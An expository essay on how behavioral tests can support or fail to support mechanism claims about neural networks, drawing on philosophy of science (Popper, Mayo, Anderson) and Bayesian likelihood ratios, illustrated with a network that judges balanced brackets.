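# Risky predictions and likelihood ratios in behavioral tests of mechanism claims

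## Mechanism claims and what behavior can show about them

A developer designs the process that trains a neural network, and this process gives the network its abilities by adjusting millions or billions of numbers, called weights. The trained network may translate or write code without anyone, including the developer, knowing the steps it uses. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps. Its findings are mechanism claims, which state what algorithm a network runs internally to produce a behavior or which of its components carry out that algorithm.

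Someone who has a network's weights can check a mechanism claim by examining the network's internals and intervening on them. Everyone else has to run a behavioral test, which uses only inputs and outputs. The tester usually predicts how the network would answer a certain input if it worked as claimed, then checks whether it gives that answer. Whether a match supports the claim depends mostly on what else could have produced the same answer.

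Interpretability researchers value prediction highly. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior or achieve some other practical goal. In a behavioral test, researchers work in the opposite direction and infer the mechanism from a successful prediction, which is much less safe.

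### A network that judges brackets

Suppose a network reads a string of round brackets and outputs True if they balance and False if they don't. It could do this by counting, and output True if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Or it could track nesting, so that every closing bracket has to close an earlier opening bracket.

Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j characters of a string of length n. The counting rule requires only that o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule also requires that o(j) ≥ c(j) at every position j from 1 to n. The two rules disagree on the string `())(`. The counting rule accepts it because it has two brackets of each kind, but the nesting rule rejects it because the first three characters include two closing brackets and only one opening bracket.

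Now suppose that the training data contained no string of this sort, only properly nested strings and strings with unequal counts. Both rules are perfect on such data. If the network makes no mistakes on another thousand strings from the same source, we learn that it is good at the task, but not whether it counts or tracks nesting. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) trained 270 small networks in this setup, and *Patterning* (2026) uses it too.

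The remedy is easy to apply to brackets because both rules are short and anyone can work out which strings they disagree on. About one in eight strings of 40 brackets has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, so a tester drawing strings at random would soon find one. With a language model and a vaguer task, often no one knows which inputs the training data left out or what the other rule is.

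### Function, algorithm and components

"The network tracks nesting" can mean three different things, and behavior bears on them very unequally.

The claim can mean that the network computes a certain mathematical function, which is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Here, the function returns True for a string exactly when the string satisfies the nesting rule. This reading doesn't specify how the network computes the function.

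It can also mean that the network computes this function by a particular algorithm, and several algorithms would work. The network might keep a running tally, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, and output False if the tally ever drops below zero or ends above it. It might instead repeatedly delete adjacent pairs `()` until none remain, and output True if the string is then empty. These procedures have little in common, but they give the same output for every string.

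Or the speaker may mean that particular components of the network do the tallying. Li and colleagues borrow a similar division from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished computational, algorithmic and implementational levels of analysis.

Claims about components use several technical terms. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass text, cut into words or pieces of words (tokens), through a stack of layers. An attention head is a part of a layer that gathers information from other tokens, weighting some more than others. A feature is a property of the input, such as "inside an open bracket", that the network represents in its internal activity. A circuit is a set of connected components that together do one job. Ablation means disabling a component to see what goes wrong. A component claim about the bracket network might be that one attention head picks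 out the positions where the text so far has more closing brackets than opening ones, and that ablating this head ruins the network's judgments. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons and single attention heads often respond to several kinds of thing, so these units are less tidy than the terms suggest.

Strictly, only the claims about algorithm and components are mechanism claims. The function matters because every algorithm claim implies one, and behavioral tests bear on algorithm claims mostly through that implication. For example, if the network keeps a running tally without error, it must reject `())(`. Accepting the string would therefore count against the tally claim, while rejecting it would be consistent with both the tally claim and the claim about deleting pairs.

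### What a tester without the weights cannot do

A researcher with internal access can also record the network's activity at every layer while it reads a string. If the network keeps a tally, its activity should contain a quantity that rises and falls with bracket depth, and overwriting that quantity mid-string should change the answer in a way she can predict. A network that deletes pairs would not need such a quantity. She can also ablate heads one at a time, or copy activity from one run into another and check whether the answer changes to match the run it was copied from.

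Outsiders cannot do any of this with a closed model, whose weights only its developer can inspect. They use an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. Some APIs also return the probabilities the model gave to particular tokens, which are more detailed than text but are still outputs.

Outsiders have few ways to check a laboratory's findings about the inside of its own closed model, such as Anthropic's account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. They cannot repeat the ablations, look for a second circuit that the laboratory missed, or check what else the reported components do. They can only work out what the claim implies for the model's outputs and test whether the outputs match. Having no other option is a good reason to run a behavioral test, but it does not affect how strong the resulting evidence is.

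Internal access lets a researcher distinguish between rival explanations that predict the same behavior on every input, though more than one explanation can survive even a full inspection.

### Why finitely many outputs fit many mechanisms

Philosophers of science speak of underdetermination when the evidence fits more than one theory. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example that he takes from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each of them unchanged. The obvious hypothesis is that it returns whatever it receives. Then it receives 6 and returns 126. A rule that fits all six results is

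(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

because the product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. The rule goes on to predict 727 for input 7 and 2,528 for input 8, and suppose the computer obliges. Now the programmer turns up and explains that the machine does not add n at the end. It adds 2n − n.

After five inputs, one more query could still separate "returns its input" from the long formula, and the number 6 did. But no query can separate adding n from adding 2n − n. Buller calls two procedures weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if, in addition, their intermediate states match one to one and follow each other in the same order. The programmer's rule and the formula are weakly but not strongly equivalent. Buller notes that if one algorithm computes a function, indefinitely many do. Every claim about an algorithm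 therefore has rivals that no query can rule out.

Flanagan was inclined to count both rules as explanations of the machine. Buller objects that they are incompatible hypotheses about which states the machine passes through. If the rules are meant as mechanism claims, Buller has to be right, because a mechanism claim is about those intermediate states.

There are also always more rival explanations that a further query could separate. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, strings of 40 brackets. A tester who tried a million of them, for example, would have seen about one in a million, and any rule about the others would fit the results. Most such rules are implausible, but some are serious possibilities for real networks. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) cites earlier work in which researchers constructed transformer weights by hand and showed that very different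 solutions can perform equally well on the training distribution.

### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists had the same difficulty with the human mind in the 1970s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes experiments in which Roger Shepard and his students found evidence that people rotate mental images, and Stephen Kosslyn's group found that people take longer to scan between parts of an imagined scene that are farther apart. Kosslyn, Shepard and others concluded that the mind holds images in a spatial form, rather like a picture. Their opponents held that it uses abstract descriptions, more like sentences.

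Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioral data could settle how mental images are represented. A claim about representation predicts nothing without a claim about the process that works on the representation. So a suitable change in the assumed process can offset a change in the assumed representation and leave the predictions the same.

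His proof shows how to build the rival theory. The original theory has three operations. E encodes a stimulus as an internal representation, T transforms one representation into the next, and D turns the last one into a response. The rival uses another format, chosen so that a computable function f translates each old representation into exactly one new one and the inverse f⁻¹ translates it back. The rival encodes a stimulus by applying E and then f. Its transformation is T* = f T f⁻¹, read from right to left: it translates back into the old format, applies T, and translates forward again. Its response operation is D* = D f⁻¹. Whenever T leads from one representation to another, T* leads from the translation of the first to the translation of the second. D* then translates the last representation back before applying D, so both theories give the same response.

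The rival goes through the same number of steps, so it also reproduces the reaction times, provided each step takes as long as its counterpart. Because the detour through f and f⁻¹ takes extra time, Anderson had to suppose that the rival system computes fast enough to compensate. He thought that too little was known about the brain to rule this out, and that in practice a simpler T* can usually be found anyway.

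He gave an example in which it does. People see a tilted letter R and have to decide whether it is a normal R or its mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind holds a grid of ones and zeros, turns it in small steps until the letter is upright, and compares it with a stored grid. On Anderson's rival theory, the mind holds a list of statements about line segments, their lengths and their angles to the letter's axis, and each step changes the angles a little. A steeper tilt takes more steps on this theory too, even though no picture turns. The same kind of substitution works for the bracket network. Its running tally could be a number or a pile of marks, one for each open bracket. Adding one to the number would correspond to putting a mark on the pile, and both versions would give the same answer for every string of brackets.

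In an early reply, *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) accepted that Anderson had proved a theorem but denied that it supported his conclusions. Among the fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of the rival theories. This is a good objection, because the recipe requires that function. Hayes-Roth also denied that a description theory deserves equal credit just because someone can make it account for data that supported the image theory, and he held that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

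Zenon Pylyshyn favored descriptions, but he attacked Anderson's argument in 1979. Looking back on the dispute in *Rules and Representations*, Pylyshyn (1988) complained that Anderson had overlooked the difference between a process's output and the evidence about the steps that produce it. Suppose two theories predict the same reaction times, but one derives them from an equation and the other from the number of operations it posits. Psychologists would prefer the second, and Pylyshyn thinks they would be right. This argument works against a rival that derives its times from an equation, but it is weaker against the rival in Anderson's proof, which also derives its times from its steps, though only by using the assumption about speed.

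Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most observers came to find the equivalence not very interesting or important. It is probably a special case of the Duhem-Quine thesis, which holds that a theory can fit any evidence if its defenders may add any further assumptions, however contrived. That verdict makes the theorem less important without refuting it, and it doesn't settle which rival theories are contrived and which deserve attention.

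Anderson hoped that parsimony and efficiency would help decide at least whether the mind uses one code or two. Buller is warier, citing a 1966 experiment in which people checked whether a digit had been on a short list they had just seen, and apparently scanned the whole list in memory even after finding the digit. If the brain wastes effort on so simple a task, elegance is a poor guide to how it works, and it may be a worse guide to how neural networks do. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small transformer that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using Fourier transforms, where a person might simply carry digits. Researchers understood this only in retrospect, and a tester who had ruled out every unnatural-looking mechanism would have missed it.

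Anderson's exception for decisive physiological data carries over to networks. He granted that the issue would seem settled if we could open the brain and watch it operate on pictures or on propositions. Researchers with a network's weights have something close to that, while API users are in Anderson's position. API users may be slightly worse off, because psychologists had reaction times, whereas a standard transformer sends every token through the same layers whatever the problem.

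If a model fails a behavioral test, every model that predicts the same behavior fails too. Behavioral tests can therefore rule out whole families of mechanisms, though they cannot distinguish between mechanisms within a family.

Buller builds this into his notion of relevant evidence: data bear on a choice among theories only if they give grounds for preferring one of them to another. He says he assumes this without argument, but the bracket network provides a fair argument for it. The counting rule and the nesting rule both predict that the network will accept `(())`, so that result doesn't help us choose between them. For `())(`, the nesting rule predicts rejection and the counting rule predicts acceptance, so when the network rejects it, the result favors nesting over counting. The same result doesn't help us choose between the running tally and the deletion of pairs, because a confirmed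 prediction supports a mechanism claim only against rival mechanisms that predicted something else.

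## Risky predictions and severe tests

Some claims fit any answer a network could give, so no answer supports them. The philosopher Karl Popper saw this fault in several popular theories of his day. In *Science; Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), he recalled that friends who admired Marx, Freud or the psychologist Alfred Adler "saw confirming instances everywhere". The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2018), in *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, retells one of his examples, in which followers of Adler can attribute a man's behavior to an inferiority complex whether he jumps into the water to save a child or fails to save her.

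Mechanism claims can have the same fault. Suppose someone says that the bracket network contains a partly formed mechanism for tracking nesting. If the network rejects `())(`, they can say the mechanism worked, and if it accepts the string, they can say the mechanism had not formed enough. The claim fits both results, so neither can refute it.

### Popper's demand

Popper proposed that "confirmations should count only if they are the result of risky predictions" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018). He called a prediction risky if people without the theory would have expected something incompatible with the theory. If e is the predicted event and b is everything we would believe without the theory, Popper's condition is that P(e | b), the probability of e given b, is low.

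His model example was general relativity. In 1919 Arthur Eddington used a solar eclipse to measure how far the sun bends light from distant stars. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) points out that Einstein's theory and Newton's gave sharply different figures, so at least one had to fail.

Popper also wanted tests to be severe. In a passage Mayo (2006) quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Its Failure to Withstand Critical Scrutiny*, he described severe tests as serious attempts to refute a theory, especially by looking for faults where existing knowledge suggests they might be. A low P(e | b) means the result would be surprising, but it doesn't measure how hard anyone looked for faults. Mayo says Popper denied that a formula could capture severity, and thinks he had noticed something important. A formula that relates only a hypothesis to its evidence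 ignores how the researcher arrived at either.

Popper called a theory that passes severe tests "corroborated", but he denied that passing makes it probable. He accepted David Hume's argument that past observations cannot justify conclusions about unobserved cases, so he thought no run of successes could raise a theory's probability. He also thought scientists should not aim for high probability. The more a theory says, the more ways it can be false, so a scientist who cared only about being probably right would only describe what she can observe.

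Corroboration is then only a report on past performance, which is too little for most purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Popper could not reconcile his rejection of induction with his advice to accept successful theories tentatively. Mayo adds that Popper could not even call a test severe, because that means the test would probably have exposed a false theory, which is a claim about its reliability. If a network passes a severe test of the nesting claim, we want to know what it will do with strings that nobody has tried. We can keep Popper's demand for risky predictions and still draw inductive conclusions about those strings, which he refused to do.

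### Surprising compared with what?

Popper's condition depends on what people would have expected without the theory, and he at first took this to mean that the predicted fact must not already be known. Mercury's orbit is the standard counterexample. Astronomers already knew that the orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory did not explain, but physicists still counted the drift as strong evidence for general relativity, which explained it.

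The philosopher Alan Musgrave gave a better criterion in 1974. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counted a prediction as novel if it did not also follow from the best available rival theory. Mercury's drift counts as novel by this criterion because it did not follow straightforwardly from Newtonian mechanics. Popper eventually held a similar view, according to a letter he sent Mayo.

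Musgrave's version is the right one for testing mechanism claims. Suppose a tester who believes that the bracket network tracks nesting predicts that it will accept twenty opening brackets followed by twenty closing ones, although nothing in the training data was nested so deeply. Success would surprise someone who thinks that networks only memorize their training data. But a network that follows the counting rule would also accept this string. The success is therefore evidence against memorization, but it doesn't help us decide whether the network counts or tracks nesting. If counting is the best rival, the prediction is not novel by Musgrave's criterion, however much its success surprised people.

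The philosopher John Worrall objected that this criterion favors whichever theory came first. If one hypothesis already predicts a result, predicting it can't count in favor of any later hypothesis, and it is hard to see why the order should matter. The objection works if a result either supports a theory or doesn't, but it is much weaker if support is always relative to a particular rival. In that case, the deep string supports both counting and nesting over memorization, regardless of which was proposed first, and supports neither of them over the other.

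The words "best available" are also a problem when nobody has proposed a decent rival, because almost any prediction will then count as novel. Researchers who have just found an attractive mechanism are often in this position, since they have spent far more time on their own idea than on the alternatives.

### What the test could have caught

Mayo shifts attention from the prediction to the test. Her severity requirement has two parts. Data warrant a hypothesis H only if H agrees with the data and if, with high probability, H would not have passed the test so well had it been false. A review of her 1996 book, The Bactra Review's *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, turns the second part into a formula. In slightly simpler notation, let d(x, H) measure how badly an outcome x fits H, let e be the actual outcome, and let X be whatever outcome the test would produce if H were false.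 The severity with which H passed is then

P( d(X, H) > d(e, H) | H is false ),

the probability of a worse fit than the one observed.

One of her examples comes from biology. Researchers studying kuru, a fatal brain disease, came to suspect that its infectious agent was a protein with no nucleic acid, although biologists believed that every infectious agent had some. They exposed such agents to ultraviolet light, boiling, hospital disinfectants and other treatments that destroy viruses and bacteria, and the agents survived. Their survival was good evidence that they had no nucleic acid because at least one of the treatments should have destroyed them if they had any, rather than because the result was surprising. Substances that attack proteins did deactivate them.

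A prediction can also be surprising without being severely tested. Mayo (1996), in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, argues that some novel tests are not severe and some severe tests are not novel. A researcher who knows what her theory predicts can interpret results generously or report them selectively. Suppose she predicts a strange error, tries fifty wordings of a prompt and publishes the one that produced it. If a model without the claimed mechanism has a one-in-twenty chance of making the error on each wording, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Anyone who saw only the published prompt would think the prediction was risky, even though the procedure was very likely to produce the error without the mechanism.

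Van Dongen and colleagues think that Mayo's account ignores rival hypotheses. They discuss her example of a plant that discharges hot water, normally at 150 degrees Fahrenheit, where 153 would be an emergency. A hundred measurements average 152 degrees, with a standard error of 1. If the true mean were 153, an average of 152 or less would occur about 16 percent of the time, so the claim that the water is hotter than 153 has a severity of only 0.16. They point out that the severity would still be 0.16 if the normal temperature were 100 degrees, although an average of 152 would then be alarming. Mayo has a partial answer, because the same measurements severely test the weaker claim that the water is hotter than 150. At a plant that normally runs at 100 degrees, that would be reason enough to act.

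For mechanism claims, though, the critics are right that severity has to be relative to rivals. Suppose we test the claim that the bracket network keeps a running tally by giving it `())(`. The test would certainly show that the claim is false if the network compared total counts, but could not if the network deleted adjacent pairs. "If the claim is false" covers both cases, so the test has no single severity until someone specifies the rival or how much weight each rival should get.

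This also helps with the complaint that surprise depends on the observer. A newcomer to language models may find far more of their behavior surprising than an engineer who has worked on them for years, but it would be odd if the same result were therefore stronger evidence for the newcomer. Mayo answers that a test's capacity to uncover mistakes is a real property of the test. For small networks, a researcher could measure it by training a hundred of them, checking their internals to find the ones that work by counting, and seeing how many of those accept `())(`. This is hard to do for a large language model, so the tester has to estimate. She also has to judge which rivals to consider. But if she overlooks a plausible rival that would have passed the same test, she has misjudged the test's severity, and someone else can correct the mistake.

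### Why a good fit is weak evidence

For much of his career, the psychologist Paul Meehl criticized his colleagues for running tests their theories could hardly fail. Van Dongen and colleagues borrow his example of two weather forecasts for Turin, one for rain on three days next month and the other for rain on the third, the fourth and the seventh. A 30-day month has 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, possible patterns of wet and dry days. The vaguer forecast is correct for 4,060 of them and the precise forecast for only one. These patterns are not equally likely, so the counts are not probabilities, but most people would be far more impressed if the precise forecast came true.

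Meehl mainly criticized the habit of supporting a theory by rejecting the hypothesis of no difference. A psychologist predicts that two groups will differ, finds a statistically significant difference, and takes it as support for her explanation. Meehl worried that a large enough sample makes even a trivial difference significant, so the prediction gets safer as the sample grows. The same worry applies to testing a model through an API, where queries are cheap. With a hundred thousand of them, a tester could probably find a significant difference in accuracy between almost any two kinds of prompt.

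Mayo and Meehl agree that a real effect does not establish a particular explanation of it, but Mayo thinks Meehl was wrong to blame the statistician Ronald Fisher, who had himself warned against that inference. A tester who shows that accuracy falls on long inputs still has to show why.

In van Dongen and colleagues' account, the psychologists Seth Roberts and Harold Pashler argued in 2000 that a good fit to the data is no evidence for a theory that did not constrain the possible outcomes. A theory with enough adjustable parameters can fit almost any data. A fit is strong evidence only when the theory allows a narrow range of outcomes, the data fall within that range, and the measurements are precise enough to show it.

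Van Dongen and colleagues illustrate this numerically with an invented trial of two treatments for traumatized veterans. Under the vague hypothesis, treatment A succeeds less than half the time and treatment B more than half. Under the specific hypothesis, A succeeds 20 to 30 percent of the time and B 70 to 80 percent. They calculate how many times more probable the data are under each hypothesis than under a baseline on which any pair of success rates is equally likely. The data fit both hypotheses as well as possible, with success rates of exactly 25 and 75 percent.

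| Patients per treatment | Vague hypothesis | Specific hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.64 | 4.37 |
| 20 | 3.89 | 16.53 |

The specific hypothesis gets more support from four patients per treatment than the vague one gets from twenty. The vague hypothesis allows a quarter of all possible pairs of success rates, so it can never make the data more than four times as probable as the baseline does. More patients would hardly have raised its score. The specific hypothesis allows one pair in a hundred, so it can make the data up to 100 times as probable. It is also riskier, because its score falls quickly toward zero when the results lie outside the predicted range.

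### Four predictions from one claim

The same mechanism claim can produce predictions that differ greatly in risk. Suppose a team reports that the bracket network keeps a running tally that cannot go above ten. At ten, further opening brackets leave the tally unchanged, while each closing bracket still subtracts one. A tester without access to the weights could derive the following predictions, each adding a detail to the one above it.

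| Prediction | What it means here | What else would lead us to expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance will drop | The network makes more mistakes on longer strings | Almost any mechanism, beyond the lengths seen in training |
| It will drop on this class of inputs | The mistakes occur on strings nested more than ten deep, and equally long shallow strings cause no trouble | A network that guesses whenever the nesting is unfamiliar |
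| The errors will have this form | The network rejects deep strings that balance and accepts some that have too few closing brackets | A tally that gradually loses count as nesting deepens |
| The errors will have this size | After 13 opening brackets in a row, the network accepts exactly ten closing ones, and after 15 it again accepts exactly ten | Hardly anything except a limit of ten |

The predictions get riskier down the table whatever the true mechanism is, because any network that fulfills the prediction about size also fulfills the three above it, and a statement can never be more probable than one that follows from it. This holds only because the predictions are nested. Otherwise, a prediction about size with a very wide margin could be safer than a prediction that the network will fail on a class of inputs where nobody expects trouble.

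To see how quickly the risk can grow, suppose a rival network accepts only one number of closing brackets after 13 opening ones, and this number is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 13. The chance that it is ten is one in 13. If the number it accepts after 15 opening brackets is independent of the first and equally likely to be anything from 1 to 15, the chance that both are ten is one in 195. The same rival would almost certainly do worse on long strings, so it would nearly always fulfill the prediction that performance will drop.

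Risky predictions can also fail when the claim is nearly right. If the tally stops at eleven, the prediction about size is wrong, although the team has understood the mechanism quite well. The tester should then reject the limit of ten but keep the evidence that there is some limit. The result is harder to interpret if the prediction depended on other assumptions that might be false. According to *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Meehl held that the gain or loss from a test depends on both how risky the prediction is and how far we trust those assumptions.

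### Falsifiability among interpretability researchers

Interpretability researchers have drawn on Popper mainly for the idea of falsifiability, the requirement that some possible result would show a claim to be wrong. In 2020, Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos criticized the field for valuing intuition over falsifiable hypotheses. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the methods they criticized included attention heatmaps, which show which parts of an input a model weights heavily, and pictures of what individual components respond to. These can help a researcher form ideas about a network without committing her to anything that a later experiment could contradict.

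Lee and colleagues think mechanistic work does better because its claims are more often at least weakly falsifiable, but they find that many still fall short. Intervening on a proposed feature often changes several behaviors at once, or changes the behavior on some inputs but not on similar ones. Several features may also seem to control the same behavior. In one case they cite, researchers had linked a feature to refusing requests in chat data, but the link did not carry over to ordinary web text. If a feature can do different things in different contexts, its defenders can explain away nearly any failed intervention. Lee and colleagues therefore ask for a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success and failure.

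Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and make falsifiability part of the definition of the field. They say a mechanistic explanation must also concern the network itself, refer to things that exist in it, and trace the causal steps from input to output. They distinguish behavioral faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where its intermediate steps also match the model's. This resembles Buller's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. A tester with only API access can check only behavioral faithfulness.

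Falsifiability is a weak requirement. "Performance will drop on longer strings" is falsifiable, since performance might not drop. Mayo notes that Popper regarded astrology and Marxism as falsifiable, and she faults the people who cling to a theory after it has failed. She suggests asking whether an inquiry, rather than a theory, is scientific. The claim that the tally stops at ten could be refuted in several ways, but a tester who checks only whether accuracy falls on longer strings has barely tested it.

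## The likelihood ratio of a behavioral result

A tester whose risky prediction comes true can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much more confident in the claim she should be. She needs the probability of the result if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. The arithmetic takes a few lines, but the second probability is hard to estimate because a claim can be false in ways that nobody has thought of.

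In the bracket network example, let M be the claim that the network tracks nesting. M includes keeping a running tally, deleting pairs and every other procedure that gives the same answers, because no behavioral result could distinguish them. All probabilities for M and its rivals are illustrative rather than measured.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose the tester observes a result E, and write ¬M for "M is false". Bayes' rule, a theorem about conditional probabilities, gives the probability of each after the result:

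P(M | E) = P(E | M) × P(M) / P(E)

P(¬M | E) = P(E | ¬M) × P(¬M) / P(E)

Dividing the upper line by the lower one cancels P(E) and leaves

P(M | E) / P(¬M | E) = [P(M) / P(¬M)] × [P(E | M) / P(E | ¬M)].

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds on M after the result. They equal the prior odds, the tester's odds before the result, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.20 means odds of 0.25, or one to four. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o). A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of M, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged.

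People who skip this calculation risk the base-rate fallacy, which Dethier describes as confusing the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. If a network that tracks nesting has a 90 percent chance of accepting a certain string, it doesn't follow that a network that accepts the string has a 90 percent chance of tracking nesting, because other kinds of networks may accept it too.

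I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, argues that the likelihood ratio is the right measure of what a result contributes. He assumes that the weight of a piece of evidence depends only on its probability if the hypothesis is true and its probability if the hypothesis is false, and that the final probability of the hypothesis depends only on this weight and the initial probability. It follows that the weight must be a function of the ratio of the evidence's two probabilities. Good rejects measuring evidence by how much the probability of the hypothesis rises, because a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 would then count the same as a rise from 0.75 to certainty.

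Good defines the weight of evidence as the logarithm of the ratio, so that weights can be added instead of multiplying ratios. The idea came from wartime codebreaking at Bletchley, where Alan Turing used base-10 logarithms and called the unit a ban. A deciban is a tenth of a ban. Good illustrates the unit with a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six contributes a ratio of 2, or 3 decibans, in favor of loading. Any other number contributes a ratio of 4/5, or about −1 deciban. Good thought a deciban was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that people could perceive, which is a good reason not to quote ratios to three decimal places.

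Many statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor and keep the name "likelihood ratio" for comparing two hypotheses that each fix the probability of the data. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the simpler likelihood ratio to Johann Lambert in 1760.

### How large is large?

The statistician Richard Royall proposed that a ratio of 8 is fairly strong evidence and a ratio of 32 is strong. He based these numbers on an urn that contains either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones. Someone draws balls one at a time, putting each back before the next draw. Drawing a white ball is certain if all the balls are white and has a probability of one half otherwise, so each white ball doubles the ratio. Three in a row give 2³ = 8 and five in a row give 2⁵ = 32. Anyone who finds three white balls only mildly persuasive should find a ratio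 of 8 from any other source only mildly persuasive too.

The philosopher Ian Hacking came to doubt that equal likelihood ratios always mean equal support. In 1965 he had stated the law of likelihood, that data favor whichever hypothesis made them more probable. Mayo (2018), in *Tour II Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence*, quotes an example that helped change his mind. An army captures an enemy tank at random and finds the serial number 2176, knowing that the numbers start at 1. Under this law, the best-supported hypothesis is that the enemy made exactly 2,176 tanks, because a larger fleet would have made that serial number less probable. Hacking could devise measurements of the width of a grating that gave the same likelihood ratio as the serial number gives for 2,176 tanks against 3,000, but he was not inclined to say that the support was the same.

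A Bayesian can reply that the ratio multiplies the odds by the same amount in both cases. The guess of 2,176 seems absurd because any single total has a very small prior probability. This is a good reply, but Royall cannot use it, since he wanted the ratio to measure evidence without priors. His benchmarks are best treated as a rough scale.

### Several rivals at once

Royall's urn has only two possible contents, whereas a mechanism claim usually has several rivals. The probability of E if M is false is then an average over them:

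P(E | ¬M) = P(R₁ | ¬M) × P(E | R₁) + P(R₂ | ¬M) × P(E | R₂) + …

R₁, R₂ and so on are the rival mechanisms, and P(R₁ | ¬M) is R₁'s share of the probability that M is false. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose the tester has done the work of finding two rivals to M worth naming. The network might follow the counting rule, or it might go by resemblance, giving each string the answer it learned for the most similar strings in training. She gives M a prior probability of 0.20. Of the remaining probability, she gives a share of 0.6 to counting, 0.3 to resemblance, and 0.1 to the catch-all, the hypothesis that the network works in some way nobody has listed.

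She begins with the deep string of twenty opening and twenty closing brackets, and predicts that the network will accept it. If the network tracks nesting, she puts the probability of this at 0.9 rather than 1, because networks make mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. She puts it at 0.8 if the network counts, and at only 0.2 if it goes by resemblance, because it saw nothing nested so deeply in training. For the catch-all she writes 0.5, having no idea what an unlisted mechanism would do with a yes-or-no question. The average is

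0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.59,

so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.59, or about 1.5. The prior odds of 0.25 rise to 0.38, which takes the probability of M from 0.20 to about 0.28. The prediction came true and M is still probably false.

She then tries a better input. She takes a properly nested training string of 40 brackets that starts with `()()` and swaps the third and fourth characters, so that it starts with `())(`. If the network tracks nesting, it should reject the new string. It should accept the string if it counts brackets, because the totals are still equal, or if it goes by resemblance, because the string differs from a correct one in only two places. She therefore gives rejection a probability of 0.9 under M, 0.1 under each named rival and 0.5 under the catch-all. The weighted average over the rivals is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.14, so the likelihood ratio is about 6.4,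 and a rejection would raise the probability of M from 0.20 to about 0.62.

She can use the same numbers to work out how strongly a failure would count against the claim. The probability that a prediction fails is 1 minus the probability that it succeeds, so the likelihood ratio for a failure is 0.1/0.41 with the deep string and 0.1/0.86 with the swapped one.

| Result | Probability under M | Probability under ¬M | Likelihood ratio | Decibans | Probability of M afterwards |
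|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the deep string, as predicted | 0.9 | 0.59 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.28 |
| Rejects the deep string | 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −6.1 | 0.06 |
| Rejects the swapped string, as predicted | 0.9 | 0.14 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 0.62 |
| Accepts the swapped string | 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.12 | −9.3 | 0.03 |

The riskier prediction supports M more if it succeeds and counts against M more if it fails, because the named rivals make acceptance of the swapped string very probable. The deep string is a poor choice for someone who hopes to support M, since a success hardly helps M and a failure seriously damages it.

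How much a failure counts against M also depends on how firmly M implies the prediction. If the tester thought a nesting network had only an even chance of rejecting the swapped string, a failure would have a ratio of 0.5/0.86, or about 0.58, and would count only weakly against M. A success would have a ratio of about 3.6 instead of 6.4.

It is easy to overstate the evidence by computing a separate likelihood ratio against each rival and averaging the ratios. For the deep string, this gives 0.6 × 1.125 + 0.3 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 1.8, or about 2.2, when the correct figure is 1.5. The correct method is to average the rivals' likelihoods first, then divide the claim's likelihood by that average.

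The other mistake is to compare M with a convenient rival and ignore the rest. The deep string gives a ratio of 4.5 against resemblance alone. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, calls this kind of inference the fallacy of non-exhaustive contrastivism. In her example, a single white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, so it favors the hypothesis that 90 percent are white by an infinite ratio. But it does little to rule out the other possible percentages. Memorization is often the convenient rival in interpretability papers. It is easy to refute, but refuting it doesn't rule out most of the serious rivals.

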